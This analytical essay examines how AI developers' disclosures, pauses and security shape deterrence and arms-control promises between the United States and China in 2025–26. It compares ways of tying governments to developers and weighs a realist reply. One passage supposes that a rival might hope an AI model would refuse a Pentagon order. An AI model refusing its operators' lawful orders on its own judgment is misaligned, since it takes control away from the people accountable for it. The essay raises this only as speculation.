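Governments usually choose what rivals learn about their weapons. They parade some missiles, hide others and time their tests with diplomacy in mind. AI developers publish what their models can do because customers and investors want to know, and they release models when they are ready to sell them.

When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for general release, foreign governments learned about it at the same time as everyone else. Such a disclosure can help the United States, because rivals must know about a capability to be deterred by it. It can also frighten a rival into acting before the gap grows.

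The Cairo Review argues that Beijing assumes the American government and AI laboratories work closely together, and so may treat American executives' comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons as signs of official intent. Chinese officials can point to a former NSA director on OpenAI's board and to American models on classified networks. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, rejects the comparison and has said that he recommends his company's chips to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". A foreign analyst who tries to infer American intentions from these executives' statements will find several contradictory policies, none of them official.

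The government sometimes has to reassure others about discoveries it did not make. According to CNA, officials and companies at the White House meeting on 3 December repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries relating to cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Every state relies on encryption, so foreign governments had an interest in whether this was true, but they had to rely on the word of officials and companies who would both benefit from calm.

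A pause is just as hard to interpret. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that his company would postpone pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards, not to an incident. A foreign government could find this reassuring, but it could also notice that smaller research projects are continuing and that Anthropic is moving sensitive models to isolated computers, which makes its work harder to spy on. The pause is also evidence only about Anthropic's plans, not those of OpenAI or the Pentagon.

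Deterrence requires a rival to believe that a government can carry out its threats. Anthropic could not have switched off the Pentagon's copies of Claude, but a rival might still hope that a model would refuse an order. The rival could not safely count on a refusal, because it does not know what the Pentagon has tested or which other models the Pentagon has.

Threats meant to restrain the other side's companies have a similar weakness. If Beijing threatens Washington over something a developer did on its own, the people who receive the threat did not make the decision, and they can pass the pressure on only if they have some control over the company. Sanctions on the company itself would work better, but only if it has something to lose in China, and Anthropic has very little.

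### Who can promise restraint?

Governments have made binding promises about private industry before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers limited their fleets and agreed that their shipyards would not build oversized warships for countries outside the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each member to ban chemical weapons work by its citizens and companies, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants. In both cases, governments were able and willing to enforce the rules at home.

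In 2026 the push for restraint in the United States came from inside the AI industry. In a July letter, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the government to develop the means to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By September leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown on safety grounds.

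President Trump refused to slow AI development, although the companies that would have to slow down were asking for it. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation, and that his allies called the executives' concerns overblown or self-serving. Congress was divided and had not acted, so the United States could not promise a slowdown to anyone.

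The companies could not make the promise themselves. Anthropic can delay its own training, but it can't stop a competitor from overtaking it, and an agreement among competitors to slow down might break antitrust law. Amodei concluded in November that only a law could bind every developer. UA.News describes some of what he wants it to contain:

- risk assessments before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally
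- compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, with a regulator able to block a release
- independent assessors inside each company, with the same access as employees

Within hours OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something different, flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability.

A company is even less able to make promises for its government. Anthropic could not assure Beijing that the NSA will never use Mythos against Chinese networks, because the NSA decides that. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body, potentially including China, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Cairo Review suggests this could give both governments an alternative to tightening control over their laboratories. A company can propose such a body, but governments would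 have to give its inspectors the right to enter.

Beijing could make a more credible promise about its companies because it has more control over them. But its registration rules do not cover models for internal use, which would include those of a secret project. No government can take back weights that a company has already published.

A foreign promise to slow down matters less if a country can slow down alone without losing much of its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American models so closely. If American companies held back finished models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

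Limiting computing power would set developers back more, though perhaps less than people expect, because each advance needs several times as much computing as the one before. If staying at the frontier takes four times as much computing each year, a developer that gave up half its computing would fall about six months behind its own schedule rather than lose half its ability. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own and probably keep its lead.

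This is the best answer to Trump's main objection, but it depends on an estimate of how much Chinese companies gain by following. Stealing the weights would also undo the benefit of a release delay, since the thief would not have to wait.

### How rivals respond

A state that fears a rival's companies has cheaper options than balancing by arming itself or forming alliances. It can't invest in the US Air Force, but it can invest in a developer, host its data centres, hire its researchers or become a customer.

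Copying is probably the most effective response so far. By ChinaTalk's figures, following American companies closely gains Chinese developers about seven months. They train their models on the output of American ones, which is called distillation, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. They also buy cheaper versions of the same training materials and pick up ideas from blog posts. None of this requires the Chinese government to act.

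Stealing the weights would yield more. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) judged that no developer could reliably keep out criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone a capable state. Security has improved since then. Amodei says that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

A state can also attack what the companies need. In Clancy and Naugle's model, rivals try to cut off each other's chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers, and a shortage of any of these can hold back the rest. Private companies own much of this and civilians also depend on it, so a government would have to decide whether an attack on a company's power supply was an act of war.

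Allies could push back if Washington shut them out of a national AI project. Belfield points out that the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, and that they could withhold those parts and start their own project. He doubts that the threat is very credible, because the East Asian countries rely on American protection. The threat might still get them better terms.

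The United States, as the leading state, can try to stop these leaks, but its restrictions could both slow Chinese developers and push foreign customers towards their open models.

### When one country has several leading firms

A country's lead is usually the lead of its best company, not the sum of what all its companies can do. Suppose its best developer is seven months ahead of a foreign rival and its second-best is five months ahead. If the best one pauses for six months while everyone else continues, the country's lead falls only to five months. If it had been the country's only developer, the lead would have fallen to one month. Domestic competition therefore reduces the lead a country loses when one company pauses, but it also makes the pause less useful for safety, because the other companies keep advancing the frontier.

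The armed forces may not have access to the best model. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, its lead over rivals came to depend on the best developer willing to accept its terms. Having several suppliers protects a government if one refuses, but it also gives a foreign spy several targets, and the spy needs to succeed only against the least protected one.

### Four arrangements compared

Governments can choose how closely to tie themselves to developers. The entries in this table are judgments based on the historical cases and the events of 2025–26, not measurements.

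| Arrangement | Speed of progress | Mobilizable share | Credibility of the government's promises and threats | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's length | Fast while investors keep paying | Low, mostly what firms choose to sell | Weak, since officials can promise little about the firms | A dangerous release or theft before officials know about it |
| Contractor | Fast | Moderate, limited by the contract | Threats are credible while suppliers cooperate; promises cover only government work | A dispute with a supplier at a bad moment |
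| Soft nationalization | Somewhat slower, depending on the rules | High for stopping work, lower for ordering it | Promises are stronger if law backs the controls | Arbitrary decisions, and officials who become too close to the firms |
| State ownership | Probably slowest in peacetime | Highest on paper | Strongest, because one authority can start or stop the work | Loss of skilled staff, and too much power in a few hands |

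A government that owns its developers can promise to stop them, but a rival may see the ownership itself as a threat. The second-to-last column does not show this conflict.

Belfield ranks a private project, a national project and an American-led project with allies on seven qualities. He ranks the national project first for security but last for avoiding hostility, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks the private project last for legitimacy, security and safety. The allied project ranks first on five of the seven because several governments would have to agree on how to use it, but he thinks it is the least feasible.

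His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies received technology and contracts according to what they paid. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and high costs.

These rankings are Belfield's judgments, and he stresses that specialists disagree. One of his arguments has weakened since 2024. He expected computing to become so expensive that companies might need governments to share the cost, but American companies are still raising the money themselves and do not yet need money from allied governments.

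### The realist reply

Realists, who explain international politics mainly through the distribution of power among states, can accept nearly all of this without changing their theory. Waltz needed to know which states were strongest, and mobilizable power measures that better. The theory did not fail when British companies owned the cables or Krupp sold guns to Germany's future enemies, because governments took what they needed once war came. Realists would also expect competition to remove the problem, because a state that cannot use its companies will lose ground to one that can, so it will copy that state. The growing American controls of 2025–26 fit that prediction.

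The reply is persuasive about which actors count as poles, since the United States and China are the leading AI powers by any of these measures and no developer ranks with them. It also explains why governments do not leave such companies alone for long.

Balance-of-power reasoning is less persuasive about timing. Analysts usually treat a government's control over its own economy as something that changes slowly, as in Zakaria's account of the nineteenth-century United States. In AI, that control can change within a week, through an order, a lawsuit or a refused contract. Parliament had generations to bring the East India Company under control. But if a lead in AI lasts only months, a state might lose it before its government learns how to use it.

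Governments can't make commitments on behalf of their AI developers. This may not trouble realists, who have always doubted promises between rivals, but the United States and the Soviet Union did limit their nuclear missiles by treaty from 1972, and each government owned the missiles it agreed to limit. A similar agreement on AI would first require each government to decide what its own companies must do, which the US government declined to attempt in September 2026.
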